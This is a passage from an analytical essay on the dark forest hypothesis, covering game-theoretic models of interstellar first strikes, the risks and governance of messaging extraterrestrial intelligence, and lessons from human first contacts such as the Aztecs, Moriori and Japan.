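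Korhonen adds that a civilization that didn't fear retaliation would have little reason to attack, because destroying a harmless neighbor wouldn't make it safer. This applies only to neighbors that will never become dangerous. In Ou's second simulation, strong civilizations attacked weak neighbors that could still grow, and sudden leaps in technology doubled the rate of these attacks.

### Retaliating against an unknown attacker

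Gwern, by contrast, argues in *Colder Wars* that deterrence will fail in space and first strikes are almost inevitable. He lists four features that made a nuclear first strike tempting: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nothing could stop them, and the warning came too late to act on. Gwern thinks all four apply even more strongly in space, though this is doubtful for a civilization that has dispersed.

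Gwern accepts that a victim could keep the means to retaliate. A fleet could hide in deep space, listen for a regular signal from home, and set off for revenge if the signal stopped. So Gwern and Korhonen disagree mainly about whether the victim would know whom to attack. After a nuclear explosion on Earth, investigators can trace the bomb to its maker from the isotopes in the fallout. But an attacker in space could use a comet from the victim's own equivalent of the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune's orbit, and examining the comet would show only that it was local. An attacker could also steal an object from one star system and throw it at another, so that the victim took revenge on the wrong civilization.

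The objection is weak when only two civilizations are within reach and each knows of the other, because the victim has just one suspect. It is much stronger if the attacker found its target without being found, or if there are several suspects. Suppose the victim has five equally likely suspects and retaliates against one at random. If all of Korhonen's 18.5 percent risk came from the victim, it would fall to less than 4 percent. The victim could restore the deterrent by threatening all five, but carrying out the threat would mean attacking four innocent civilizations, and making it would give each of them a reason to strike first.

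Staying anonymous also restricts the attacker's choice of weapons. To use a comet from the target's own system, the attacker has to send machines there to divert it unnoticed, and the comet may then take decades to fall. A relativistic projectile arrives much sooner after its launch becomes visible, but its path points back toward the launcher unless it changed course on the way. The weapons that best conceal the attacker therefore give a watchful target the most time to stop them.

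## How unseen third parties change the case for striking

In a two-player game, each civilization has only one other to consider. Real civilizations could never be sure of that, because a third might be too faint or too well hidden to detect. If the third saw an attack, it might punish the attacker, protect the victim or become more afraid of everyone. Korhonen's formula allows for a witness that acts, but the attacker has to guess how likely that is.

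### What a witness could see

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, revises Liu Cixin's argument to account for unknown observers. Yu agrees that civilizations should hide, but not that they should destroy whatever they find. In a passage that Dam quotes, Yu compares the attacker to a hunter who shoots a child in the forest and so brings more skilled hunters looking for whoever fired. The safest policy for a civilization that discovers another is therefore to leave it alone.

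An attack's visibility depends on the weapon. A one-ton projectile at 0.99c hits with as much energy as the Sun gives off in one and a half millionths of a second, so an observer at another star could easily miss the flash. Blowing apart a planet like Earth takes several days of the Sun's output, which would be much harder to hide. Laser light that spreads past its target could reach anyone behind it. A civilization already watching the victim might also notice its activity stop, even without knowing why.

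A witness to a strike could learn where the attacker is and that it attacks. For a hidden civilization, revealing its location may be the greater loss. An expanding civilization's waste heat may already have revealed its location, so its main loss would be any reputation for being peaceful.

Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* proves that an attacker's expected payoff falls with each additional civilization that might see the strike and with each ally the target has. If the target has enough allies, waiting is better than striking no matter what the target does. More neighbors also strengthen the case for hiding, because any of them could attack.

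### Whether one neighbor implies many

Jebari and Asker argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) that unseen civilizations could prevent a Hobbesian trap. Finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist. If so many have survived close together, something may be keeping them from attacking one another, and it may protect humanity too. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack or need to strike first.

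The first step of the argument is sound. Suppose a civilization thinks it equally likely that the space within 100 light years holds an average of 10 other civilizations or an average of 0.001. It would almost certainly have a neighbor in the first case, but would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in the second. If it finds a neighbor, it should be about 99.9 percent sure that the first case is true.

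The inference from many civilizations to a mechanism that protects them is weaker, because anyone looking can find only civilizations that have survived so far. Suppose that in a peaceful region of space, ten civilizations arise every million years and last a million years on average. In a violent region, a thousand arise every million years, but others destroy them after 10,000 years on average. Both regions contain about ten civilizations at any time, so a civilization can't tell which region it is in by finding a neighbor. It can't tell from its own survival either, because every civilization that can ask the question has survived so far.

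The neighbor's age would be better evidence. A civilization that had lived openly for half a million years would be very unusual in the violent region, unless it was the one destroying the others.

Jebari and Asker also leave open what the mechanism is, and which civilizations it protects depends on the answer. If attacks fail because civilizations have dispersed, a young civilization on one planet has no protection. If civilizations survive by hiding, one whose neighbor has already found it has no protection either. If fear of witnesses deters attacks, even a weak civilization is protected, as long as its neighbor shares that fear.

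Still, the argument only has to make an attack seem unlikely enough that holding back is the better choice. In the earlier game between two fearful civilizations, that meant a chance of attack below one third. Evidence of a crowded neighborhood might lower a civilization's estimate from 40 percent to below one third, but it could hardly reassure one that was nearly certain of an attack.

### Dam's model of an incomplete list

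Dam asks how strong a case for striking can be if it rests only on what a civilization knows about the neighbor it has found. His model has these premises:

- Time passes in steps, with a first step and then n later ones. At the start, a civilization that wants to survive chooses to strike its neighbor, cooperate with it or do neither, and it keeps to that choice.
- The civilization can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby, however unlikely it is to have missed someone.
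- No attack is certain to succeed. Others can in principle detect any attack, but they may not notice it.
- Light lag delays any response by an unseen party, but the civilization can't rule out one close enough to respond by the next step.
- Unseen parties may attack the civilization, destroy its neighbor or help the civilization survive. They may also respond differently to each choice.

The value of a choice is the expected number of steps at whose start the civilization still exists. Suppose one choice is better than another if no unseen party acts. Dam proves that it remains better under every possible belief about the unseen parties exactly when

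w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Here w is the probability that an unseen party acts, and m is the expected number of extra steps the choice gives if none does. The probability that the civilization survives a step in which nobody attacks it is a, and n is the number of later steps.

The term a(n − 1) comes from the worst case for the choice. Suppose the choice is to strike. An unseen party destroys the neighbor at once, so the strike was unnecessary. It then destroys the civilization if it has struck, and otherwise protects it perfectly. The striker exists at the start of the first step and, with probability a, at the start of the next, so it expects 1 + a steps. A civilization that had held back would also survive the first step with probability a, but would then last through the remaining n − 1 steps. Striking therefore loses almost a(n − 1) steps in this case. If the worst case has probability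 w, the strike's expected advantage is about

(1 − w)m − w × a(n − 1),

which falls to zero at the threshold.

### Striking a known aggressor

Dam's main example is the most favorable one for a first strike, because the civilization knows that its neighbor will attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of success each time. The civilization's own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, and it has a 90 percent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks.

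With two later steps, a civilization that neither strikes nor cooperates is certain to exist at the start of the first step. It has a 90 percent chance of existing at the start of the second step and a chance of less than 1 percent at the start of the third. That gives

1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.91 expected steps.

If it strikes at once, it will probably have destroyed the neighbor before the attacks begin:

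1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.901) = 2.63 expected steps.

The first strike works 90 percent of the time, and when it fails, the civilization has a 1 percent chance of surviving the attack, which gives the figure 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. Striking is therefore better by m = 0.722 steps, and the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445. The table extends the calculation to longer periods and adds the thresholds that Dam finds when unseen parties can attack but can't help.

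| Later steps | Expected steps if it strikes | Expected steps if it does neither | Threshold | Threshold without helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 1.91 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 9.20 | 1.91 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over two hundred later steps, even a 4 percent chance that an unseen party acts is enough to make holding back the better choice under some belief about what that party would do. Above that threshold, whether to strike depends on what the unseen parties would do, and facts about the neighbor alone can't settle it. A civilization that expected unseen parties to attack it whatever it did, for example, might still do better by removing the aggressor.

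The case for striking is much weaker if the neighbor is only suspected of being an aggressor. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is the aggressor in the example and a 90 percent chance that it would do nothing, even after an attack. Over two later steps, m falls to 0.072 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Finding the neighbor could also raise the chance that an unseen party acts, if Jebari and Asker are right that finding one civilization suggests there are many.

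The case for relying on facts about the neighbor is stronger when unseen parties are farther away. If the civilization could assume that a response from the nearest unseen party would take at least five steps, the threshold over six later steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. A thorough search of the surrounding space is therefore valuable even if it finds nobody, although in Dam's model no search can completely rule out a closer party.

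### How much the thresholds depend on helpers

The very low threshold over two hundred steps depends on helpers having unlimited power. In the example, a civilization with no enemies still has a 10 percent chance of dying in each step, so it lasts about ten steps on average. A perfect helper could keep it alive for all two hundred, a much larger gain than it could get by destroying its neighbor. Without helpers, the threshold stays close to 0.47 however long the period is.

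Less extreme assumptions also make a large difference. If help could raise the chance of surviving a step only from 90 to 95 percent, the threshold over two hundred steps would be about 0.30. If the helper could be perfect but the civilization already had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each peaceful step, the threshold would be about 0.45. Dam assumes that some civilizations may value the survival of others but doesn't model why they would help or how often.

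The same formula also limits the case for restraint, whether that means cooperating or neither cooperating nor striking, because an unseen party might punish those choices and reward a strike. With a neighbor that reciprocates cooperation and ensures survival against everything except outside attacks, cooperating is better than doing neither under every belief only if the chance that an unseen party acts over sixty later steps is at most 0.459. Without helpers, that threshold rises to 0.85.

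When a nearby unseen party could respond at once and give unlimited help, the threshold is below one half for every choice. So if there is an even chance that someone else will act, facts about the neighbor alone can't justify any choice. Dam makes an exception for a civilization that knows every choice but one would destroy it. That civilization should make the remaining choice, whoever else may be watching.

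### How a strike could turn away a stronger attacker

An attack that reveals the attacker's position normally puts the attacker in more danger, but Dam shows that it can sometimes make the attacker safer. He calls this effect displacement. Suppose civilization A is deciding whether to strike its neighbor. A strong hostile civilization has already found A and can make only one attack, which succeeds 99 percent of the time if A is still there. A weak hostile civilization, whose attack succeeds 10 percent of the time, hasn't found A yet.

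If the decider does nothing, the strong civilization values an attack on it at 0.891, the 90 percent chance that the decider is still there multiplied by the 99 percent chance of success. If the decider strikes its neighbor, the weak civilization notices and attacks the decider first. The strong civilization is then more likely to find the decider already gone, so the value of attacking it falls to 0.803. The strong civilization instead attacks someone else, which it values at 0.847. The decider now expects to exist at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps instead of 1.97, although the neighbor it struck was no threat.

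Dam compares this to predators that get in each other's way, which makes their prey safer. In his example, displacement works only because the value of the other target falls in the narrow range between 0.803 and 0.891, and because the strong civilization knows what the weak one will do. The example therefore supports the claim that unseen parties can have surprising effects more than it supports trying to attract a weak enemy. Cooperating with the neighbor could have the same effect without violence if it revealed the decider to the weak civilization.

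### When civilizations learn from attacks they see

Kwan Hong Tan, who also wrote the two-player Bayesian game, published an agent-based simulation in September 2026 in which civilizations enter and leave a bounded galaxy. According to Dam, a civilization deciding whether to attack considers possible retaliation by its target but not by anyone else. Tan built in a rule that makes nearby observers more hostile after an attack, and finds that a dark forest arises only under some conditions. Because attackers don't anticipate how witnesses will react, the simulation can show how fear spreads after an attack, but not whether the prospect of being seen would have prevented the attack.

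In Ou's second simulation, civilizations consider the risk of exposure before they strike and become more fearful when they see others destroyed. At the standard settings, non-hostile civilizations struck 36 percent of the neighbors they found. When each strike had a 60 percent chance of revealing the attacker to everyone, the share fell to 14 percent. It also fell to 14 percent when Ou stopped civilizations from learning from the strikes they saw. The presence of witnesses can therefore make attackers more cautious, but seeing a strike can make the witnesses more likely to attack.

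In Ou's first simulation, where successful civilizations pass on their habits, the habit of striking first survived only when 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 percent of the time and no third party could see them. In eleven of twelve runs under those conditions, between 15 and 85 percent of the non-hostile civilizations had the habit.

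## Whether to reveal Earth's location

People have been sending messages to other stars since 1974 but still disagree about whether it is safe. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to possible aliens, while the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signs of them. Korhonen thinks messages carry little risk because an attacker would have so much to fear, but a Hobbesian trap could make even a friendly message dangerous. The risk depends largely on whether a listener would learn anything new from a message, since Earth is already visible in several ways.

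### The messages so far

On 16 November 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico celebrated a new radar transmitter by sending a simple 1,679-bit picture toward M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. EconoTimes' *Arecibo's 1974 Message Demonstrated Its Upgraded Radio Telescope* reports that Cornell University describes the event as symbolic rather than an attempt at contact. A reply would take about 50,000 years to arrive, and the telescope collapsed in 2020, as Williams (2026) notes in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II*.

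In 1983 two Japanese astronomers used a dish at Stanford University to send thirteen pictures to the star Altair, 16.7 light years away, to mark the fifteenth anniversary of a comics magazine. According to Williams's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (2026), the message included the structure of DNA, the evolution of humans and, at the end, the word "toast" with the chemical formula for alcohol. A prompt reply could have reached Earth around the start of 2017, but nobody has reported one.

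A large dish at Yevpatoria in Crimea sent several later messages, including Cosmic Call and a Teen Age Message with content from Russian teenagers. Another project sent music and a scientific tutorial to the planet GJ 273 b. Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, expects this message to arrive in 2029 and says a reply could reach Earth as early as 2041. He puts the planet 19 light years away, but his dates imply about 12. In 2022 Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues proposed a successor to the Arecibo message that would be longer and could be sent by telescopes in China or California.

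### How far away Earth is already detectable

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a civilization with humanity's instruments could detect present-day Earth. It assumes an hour of observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a large group of dishes now under construction, for radio signals, and 300 hours with a planned space telescope for nitrogen dioxide and city lights.

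| Sign of technology | Greatest distance (light years) |
|---|---|
| City lights | 0.036 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| Nitrogen dioxide from engines and power plants | 5.7 |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |

City lights would be invisible even from the nearest star. The nitrogen dioxide figure uses the 1980 peak concentration, which has since fallen by more than half. Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, is detectable from much farther away than anything else on the list.

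Larger antennas would detect Earth's signals from further away. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, assumed a listener with one square kilometer of antenna, about thirty times the area that Sheikh and colleagues assumed. That listener could detect the main tone of a television station at 50 light years and Arecibo's radar at 200,000, more than the width of the galaxy.

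These distances assume that the signals have had time to arrive. Radio transmission began in 1895, so nobody more than about 131 light years away can have received any yet. A radar beam like Arecibo's also covers only about a hundred-millionth of the sky at once. Transmissions to spacecraft are more regular. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports a Penn State analysis of NASA's records from 2005 to 2024, which found that an observer who stayed in line with Earth and Mars would have been inside a beam aimed at Mars 77 percent of the time. A real star would be in line only occasionally, because the planets move.

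Oxygen built up in Earth's atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, so light carrying evidence of it has already crossed the whole Milky Way. A distant astronomer would see the oxygen as a possible sign of life, but couldn't tell from it whether Earth had radio technology.

Past messages have added little to Earth's visibility. Haqq-Misra and colleagues give a rule for how far away a listener could read a signal:

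range is proportional to √(PG / Bν),

where P is the transmitter's power, G measures how narrowly the antenna focuses it, B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency. A message needs more bandwidth than a pure tone, and the extra bandwidth reduces its range. The Arecibo message was about 10 hertz wide, a hundred times the width of the radar tone, so a listener with the same antenna could have read it only to about 20,000 light years. Lone Signal, a project that sent messages from the public, used a weaker transmitter and a bandwidth of 60,000 hertz. Its range was 1.5 light years, about a third of the way to the nearest star. A patient listener further away might have noticed the signal without being able to read it.

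### The case for sending and the replies to it

The best-known supporters of METI are Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian radio engineer behind the Yevpatoria messages, and Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International. Opponents include the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, the SETI advocate John Gertz and the former American diplomat Michael Michaud. In 2015 Brin, Elon Musk and others signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message.

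Supporters of messaging aliens often argue that Earth has already given itself away. Brin replies that ordinary leakage is much fainter than a focused beam, and that people who believed everyone could already see us would have little reason to build a beacon. Opponents' arguments can also conflict. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) lists among them both that METI endangers everyone and that aliens would never detect or decode the messages, but a message nobody notices can't do any harm.

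Haqq-Misra and colleagues resolve part of this by comparing messages with existing leakage. They conclude that a message less detectable than Earth's radar adds no meaningful risk and may be worth sending for its educational value alone. But a serious attempt at contact would have to continue for hundreds or thousands of years to give a listener a fair chance of noticing, so their conclusion doesn't cover the messages most likely to succeed. Their comparison also averages over space, although a sender would choose a target. A beam aimed repeatedly at one planet 12 light years away could give its inhabitants information that they hadn't happened to get from radar pulses.

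Another argument for sending is that silence gives up the possible benefits of contact. Zaitsev pointed out that if every civilization only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. Vakoch adds that sending tests whether a deliberate signal will bring a reply, and that SETI depends on someone else being willing to transmit. Opponents answer that decades of unsuccessful listening prove little and that humanity should listen for much longer, perhaps centuries, before transmitting. Older civilizations could transmit with less to fear from a hostile listener, which strengthens the opponents' answer. A young civilization on one planet is the worst placed to go first, and it loses little by waiting if the benefits will still be there later.

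Some supporters also say that a harmful response would take centuries to arrive, but that depends on how far away the listeners are. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if the galaxy held 10,000 civilizations, the nearest would be about 2,500 light years away. Korhonen's assumption that neighbors are evenly spread would put it at about 900. At either distance, a response would take at least 1,800 years, by which time people might have spread to other stars or died out. However, a message to the planet GJ 273 b would arrive in about 12 years, and a projectile fired back at half the speed of light would take another 24, so an attack could come about 36 years after the message was sent.

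Delay also means that the senders would not be the ones to suffer. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared contact with Columbus's arrival in America, also worried that a much older civilization might have powers we can't imagine, a concern that *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) takes up. If it did, a few centuries of preparation might not help.

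### What contact could bring

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman sort the possible outcomes of contact into good, neutral and harmful in *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011). In the good scenarios, people learn from a cooperative civilization, or just learn that one exists. In the neutral ones, the aliens are undetectable, uninterested or merely a nuisance. The harmful ones include attacks by selfish aliens and by aliens who think they are acting for the greater good, for example because they expect humanity to damage other worlds. Aliens could also harm us unintentionally, through a disease or through information that people weren't ready for.

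In the scenario analysis by Baum and colleagues, the danger of contact depends on more than whether aliens are kind, because ethical aliens could attack and careless ones could do great damage. The scenarios can't show which outcome is likely, and counting them would be misleading. Baum and colleagues recommend that early messages avoid describing human biology, which a hostile listener could exploit, although the Arecibo and Altair messages both described DNA.

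### Whether evolution favors quiet civilizations

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, written in 2005 and released in 2011, the physicist Adrian Kent suggests that listeners may be dangerous even though the sky looks empty, because natural selection might work between planets. If some civilizations take over the inhabited worlds they find, conspicuous species die out and inconspicuous ones survive. The survivors may be inconspicuous without having chosen to hide, perhaps because they lacked the curiosity to explore or live in a form that others don't recognize as life.

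Kent acknowledges that a civilization that silences a conspicuous planet may reveal itself to witnesses, and that if this risk deterred everyone from attacking, conspicuous species would be safe. He therefore claims only that selection might make conspicuous species much rarer, and admits that this isn't obviously the most likely outcome. He adds that even if predators didn't want Earth, a hidden species might destroy a noisy neighbor because the noise could bring predators to the area.

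The decline of broadcasting in Ou's first simulation gives Kent's argument some support. But the argument depends on silent planets being hard to find, and oxygen reveals a planet like Earth however quiet its inhabitants are. The argument therefore works better for predators that look for technology and for neighbors that fear noise.

### Caballero's estimate of hostile civilizations

Caballero tried to estimate the danger by extrapolating from human wars. He counted the invasions that countries launched between 1915 and 2022, weighted each country's share by its share of world military spending, added the results and divided by 195, the number of countries. This gave 0.026 percent, with an upper limit of 0.028 percent. He treated this as the chance that humanity would invade another inhabited planet.

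He then assumed that a more advanced civilization would be more peaceful. The frequency of invasions has fallen by 1.15 percent a year over about 50 years, while energy use has grown by 2.24 percent a year. If both trends continued until humanity reached Type I on the Kardashev scale, about 260 years from now, the chance that a civilization is hostile would fall to 0.0014 percent. Multiplying this by 15,785, his upper figure for the number of civilizations in the galaxy, gives 0.22 hostile civilizations.

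Caballero's first step treats a country's share of past invasions as its probability of invading anyone, but these are different quantities. Dividing by the number of countries also makes the answer depend on where people draw borders. If a single world government had launched every invasion on record, the same formula would give a 100 percent chance of attack. The later steps assume that a 50-year trend will last for centuries and that aliens will follow it.

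Caballero's final comparison also contains an arithmetic error. He divides the 0.22 hostile civilizations by 40 billion habitable planets and reports a 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ percent chance that a given message reaches a hostile civilization. His inputs give 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ percent, a hundred times less. He concludes that 18 messages would carry the same risk as an impact by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but the corrected number is about 1,800. He also compares a yearly asteroid risk with a risk per message, which means little unless we know how many messages are sent each year. The estimate is more useful for showing that if habitable planets vastly outnumber civilizations, a message to any one planet will almost certainly reach nobody.

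### What difference one message makes

Haqq-Misra and colleagues define the value of transmitting as the chance of detection times the average value of contact, plus other benefits such as education, minus the cost. They set the contact term to zero if civilizations don't last long enough to hear from each other. They don't estimate the chance of detection or the value of contact, because nobody has data on aliens.

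Their formula can also separate the effect of a message from that of Earth's existing visibility. Let a be the chance that the target has a listener who would notice the message, and s the chance that such a listener would notice Earth's technology anyway. Then

value of sending = a × (1 − s) × v + d,

where v is the average value of being noticed and d is the direct benefit of the project after costs.

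Suppose that being noticed brings a 1 percent chance of losing all 8 billion people and a 20 percent chance of a benefit equal to saving 50 million lives. The expected net loss from being noticed is then equivalent to 70 million lives. Suppose also that the message's educational value equals saving one life. Caballero's figures for civilizations and habitable planets imply that a is about 1 in 2.5 million.

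| Chance a listener would notice Earth anyway (s) | Expected loss from contact | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 lives | Stay silent |
| 90% | 2.8 lives | Stay silent |
| 96.4% | 1 life | Either |
| 99% | 0.28 lives | Send |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on s. If we also counted the loss of future generations, with a thousand times as many people as are alive today, s would have to exceed 99.997 percent for sending a message to be worthwhile. If we counted only people alive today and the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, contact would be good on average, and sending a message would be worthwhile whatever the value of s.

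It also matters when the listener would have noticed Earth without the message. A civilization that would find Earth in a thousand years poses less danger than one that finds it now, if people use the time to spread out. So s should include only listeners who would have noticed Earth at about the time the message arrives. That makes it hard to argue that s is close to 100 percent, because most of the galaxy has received no radio from Earth and may know only about its oxygen.

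*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that nobody can settle whether contact would bring net benefit or harm, because the problem is formally undecidable, meaning that no general procedure could answer it in every case. This is a reason not to wait for research to provide certainty, but people can still act on rough probabilities, as they do with other risks.

### Who decides

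No treaty deals specifically with METI, so apart from ordinary radio licensing, whoever controls a powerful transmitter can decide whether to send a message. Michaud objects that sending is a matter of policy rather than science, because it aims to provoke a response from someone whose abilities and intentions nobody knows.

Leaving the choice to separate groups also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose that sending is in fact a bad idea and that each of 20 groups independently has a 10 percent chance of judging it to be a good one. The chance that at least one sends is

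1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent.

A group that stays silent can't cancel another group's message.

In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organization, adopted a voluntary declaration on what scientists should do after detecting aliens. Its SETI committee later addressed sending messages in the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). The draft proposed that the UN General Assembly consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it, and that no state transmit before international consultations. It went to the UN's space committee in 2000 but remained a proposal. It was written mainly for states, although private groups have sent several of the messages since.

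The latest revision covers much less. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the drafters invited more than 350 people to comment and tried stronger and weaker wordings of the rule on replies. The version adopted by the International Academy of Astronautics, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), asks scientists who confirm a detection not to reply until consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have finished. It leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection.

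Oddly, an astronomer who detects a signal from a star should wait for the world's agreement before replying, while someone who has detected nothing can transmit to the same star today. The distinction makes some sense, since a message is far more likely to reach a civilization if we have already heard from one there. But the Academy's reason for the rule, that a reply "is a decision that belongs to all of humanity", applies to a first message too.

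In Boyle's *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (2026), Vakoch argues that the United Nations and other international bodies have so far refused to make the subject a priority, and that only a detection will get their attention. Until then, he thinks people should keep trying to make contact, with help from experts who take the issues seriously. His complaint about the UN may be fair, but these bodies haven't consented to transmission by ignoring the subject, and experts chosen by a project that wants to transmit are unlikely to stop it.

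Gertz wants governments to ban METI. A ban would probably be easier to enforce now than later, because few antennas can send a strong signal between stars and their owners are easy to identify. Deciding what to ban is harder. A limit on power would restrict the radar that tracks dangerous asteroids, while a ban on intentional messages would still allow the most detectable transmissions. Lawmakers could instead require consultation only for messages that a listener at the target would be more likely to notice than Earth's existing radar. This would exempt most symbolic projects but require consultation for the long, repeated broadcasts that might reach someone.

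## What human first contacts can and cannot show

Many opponents of messaging cite Stephen Hawking's warning about alien visitors. In a 2010 television series, he said the outcome of a visit would be "much as when Columbus landed in America" (Time, *Cryptids*). He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and wanted other worlds to colonize (Centauri Dreams, 2010).

In Mounk's *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, Vakoch responds to Hawking's Columbus analogy by saying that Native Americans never invited Columbus, who came for his own reasons. The analogy is therefore about what happens after visitors arrive, and is no reason to think that silence would keep them away.

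Turchin defends such comparisons in *Aliens*, arguing that history is the only evidence available. But one famous disaster can't show how likely a disaster is or what causes it. Cases that ended differently are more useful because they help to separate the causes. The six cases below aren't a random sample, so the share that ended badly can't be used as the probability of a bad outcome.

### Six meetings and their outcomes

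Nobody counted the people of Mexico or Peru before the Spanish conquests, so those figures are rough.

| People | Gap in power | Population loss | Main causes of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs, from 1519 | Steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships against much larger armies | Central Mexico: from 5–25 million to about 1 million by 1605 (80–96%) | Local allies, disease, supply by sea |
| Incas, from 1532 | The same | Peru: from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620 (93%) | Civil war, disease, supply by sea |
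| Māori, from 1769 | Guns and ships, until Māori bought guns too | From about 100,000 to 42,000 by 1896 (58%) | Disease, wars between tribes, uncontrolled settlers |
| Moriori, from 1835 | Guns against a people whose law forbade killing | From about 1,700 to 101 by 1862 (94%) | Killing, slavery, disease |
| Japan, 1853 | Steamships and modern guns against outdated cannons | No lasting fall | A threat, and a government able to give way |
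| Isolated peoples today | Modern states against bows and arrows | Unknown on North Sentinel Island; often more than half where outsiders made contact in the Amazon | A decision to stay away |

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec Empire alone. When he besieged the capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies from among the empire's enemies, especially the people of Tlaxcala. Smallpox had struck the city the year before and killed the new emperor. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother. Many people on the losing side then helped the Spaniards.

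The anthropologist Douglas Raybeck, in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), blames the Aztec defeat largely on the emperor Montezuma's belief that Cortés was a god. Many historians reject this story, which rests on accounts written decades after the conquest. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who discusses such myths in *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), uses the same meeting as an example when she asks what really happened in famous first contacts. If the story is set aside, the Aztec defeat is better evidence about political division than about superstition.

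The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand. They and the Māori had the same Polynesian ancestors but had lived apart for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori displaced by wars at home arrived with guns on a European ship. A Moriori council debated whether to fight and chose to offer peace. The newcomers killed roughly 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. About a thousand New Zealanders identify as Moriori today.

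In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry brought four warships to the bay outside Edo, now Tokyo, to force Japan to open its ports to trade. Michaud writes that Perry threatened to destroy the Japanese if they fought, and had his ships fire blanks from their 73 cannons. Neither side killed anyone, and Japan signed an agreement the next year. The Japanese had lived with the diseases of mainland Asia for centuries, so contact did not cause a collapse like Mexico's, although a cholera epidemic killed many people in 1858. Rebels overthrew the government in 1868, and within two generations Japan was a world power.

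New Zealand had a slower and more confused first contact. After Captain James Cook's visit in 1769, whalers, sealers and traders arrived, and no government controlled them. Traders sold guns to Māori, and tribes with guns attacked tribes that did not yet have them, in wars that killed perhaps 20,000 people. Reports of atrocities by sailors led the Anglican Church to ask Britain to send an official, but the one who arrived in 1833 had no troops. When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, there were only about 2,000 settlers among some 80,000 Māori. Settlers outnumbered Māori within twenty years, and the two sides fought over land until 1872.

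Some governments now avoid contact with isolated peoples. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, where perhaps 50 to 200 people drive off strangers with arrows. On nearby islands, the Great Andamanese declined from about 5,000 when the British settled there in 1858 to about 20 a century later. In Brazil, the Panará fell from perhaps 350 people to 79 within two years of contact in 1973. Brazil adopted a policy in 1987 of protecting isolated peoples' land without approaching them, but illegal miners and loggers still enter it.

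### Mechanisms that could carry over

In all six cases, the stronger side could reach the weaker side's home but not the reverse. The Aztecs, for example, had no fleet that could threaten Seville. An expanding civilization that found a species on a single planet would have the same advantage, whatever either side's biology. But Japan and North Sentinel suffered far less than Mexico, although the gap in power was large there too. A large gap lets the stronger side choose what happens, so the outcome depends heavily on its aims. The weaker side's good behavior may not protect it at all, as happened with the Moriori.

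Internal division could matter just as much in space. Raybeck expects many nations to seek a monopoly on dealings with aliens, and a visitor could exploit such divisions as Cortés did. Divisions among the newcomers can also help the weaker side. The Iroquois, a confederacy of nations in northeastern North America, got guns because European powers were rivals. For a long time, the confederacy played the French and the English against each other. This strategy stopped working during the American Revolution, when American forces destroyed Iroquois villages because the confederacy supported Britain.

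Misunderstanding would probably be worse between species, because humans and aliens would have no translators. Human groups have misunderstood each other even with translators. Perry's officers and the Japanese could talk because both sides had people who knew Dutch, but Perry still thought he had made his agreement with the emperor's representatives, when the shogun actually ruled the country. Missionaries translated the Treaty of Waitangi into Māori, but the chiefs gave Britain sovereignty in the English text, while the Māori text gave it something closer to a right to govern and left the chiefs their authority.

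Studying another civilization from a distance may not help much. During the Second World War, the US government asked the anthropologist Ruth Benedict to explain Japanese behavior. She couldn't visit Japan, so she interviewed Japanese Americans in internment camps, who had good reason to answer carefully. John Traphagan recounts in NASA's volume how her book shaped Western research on Japan for decades. He expects people to build a picture of aliens from equally thin evidence and then treat it as knowledge.

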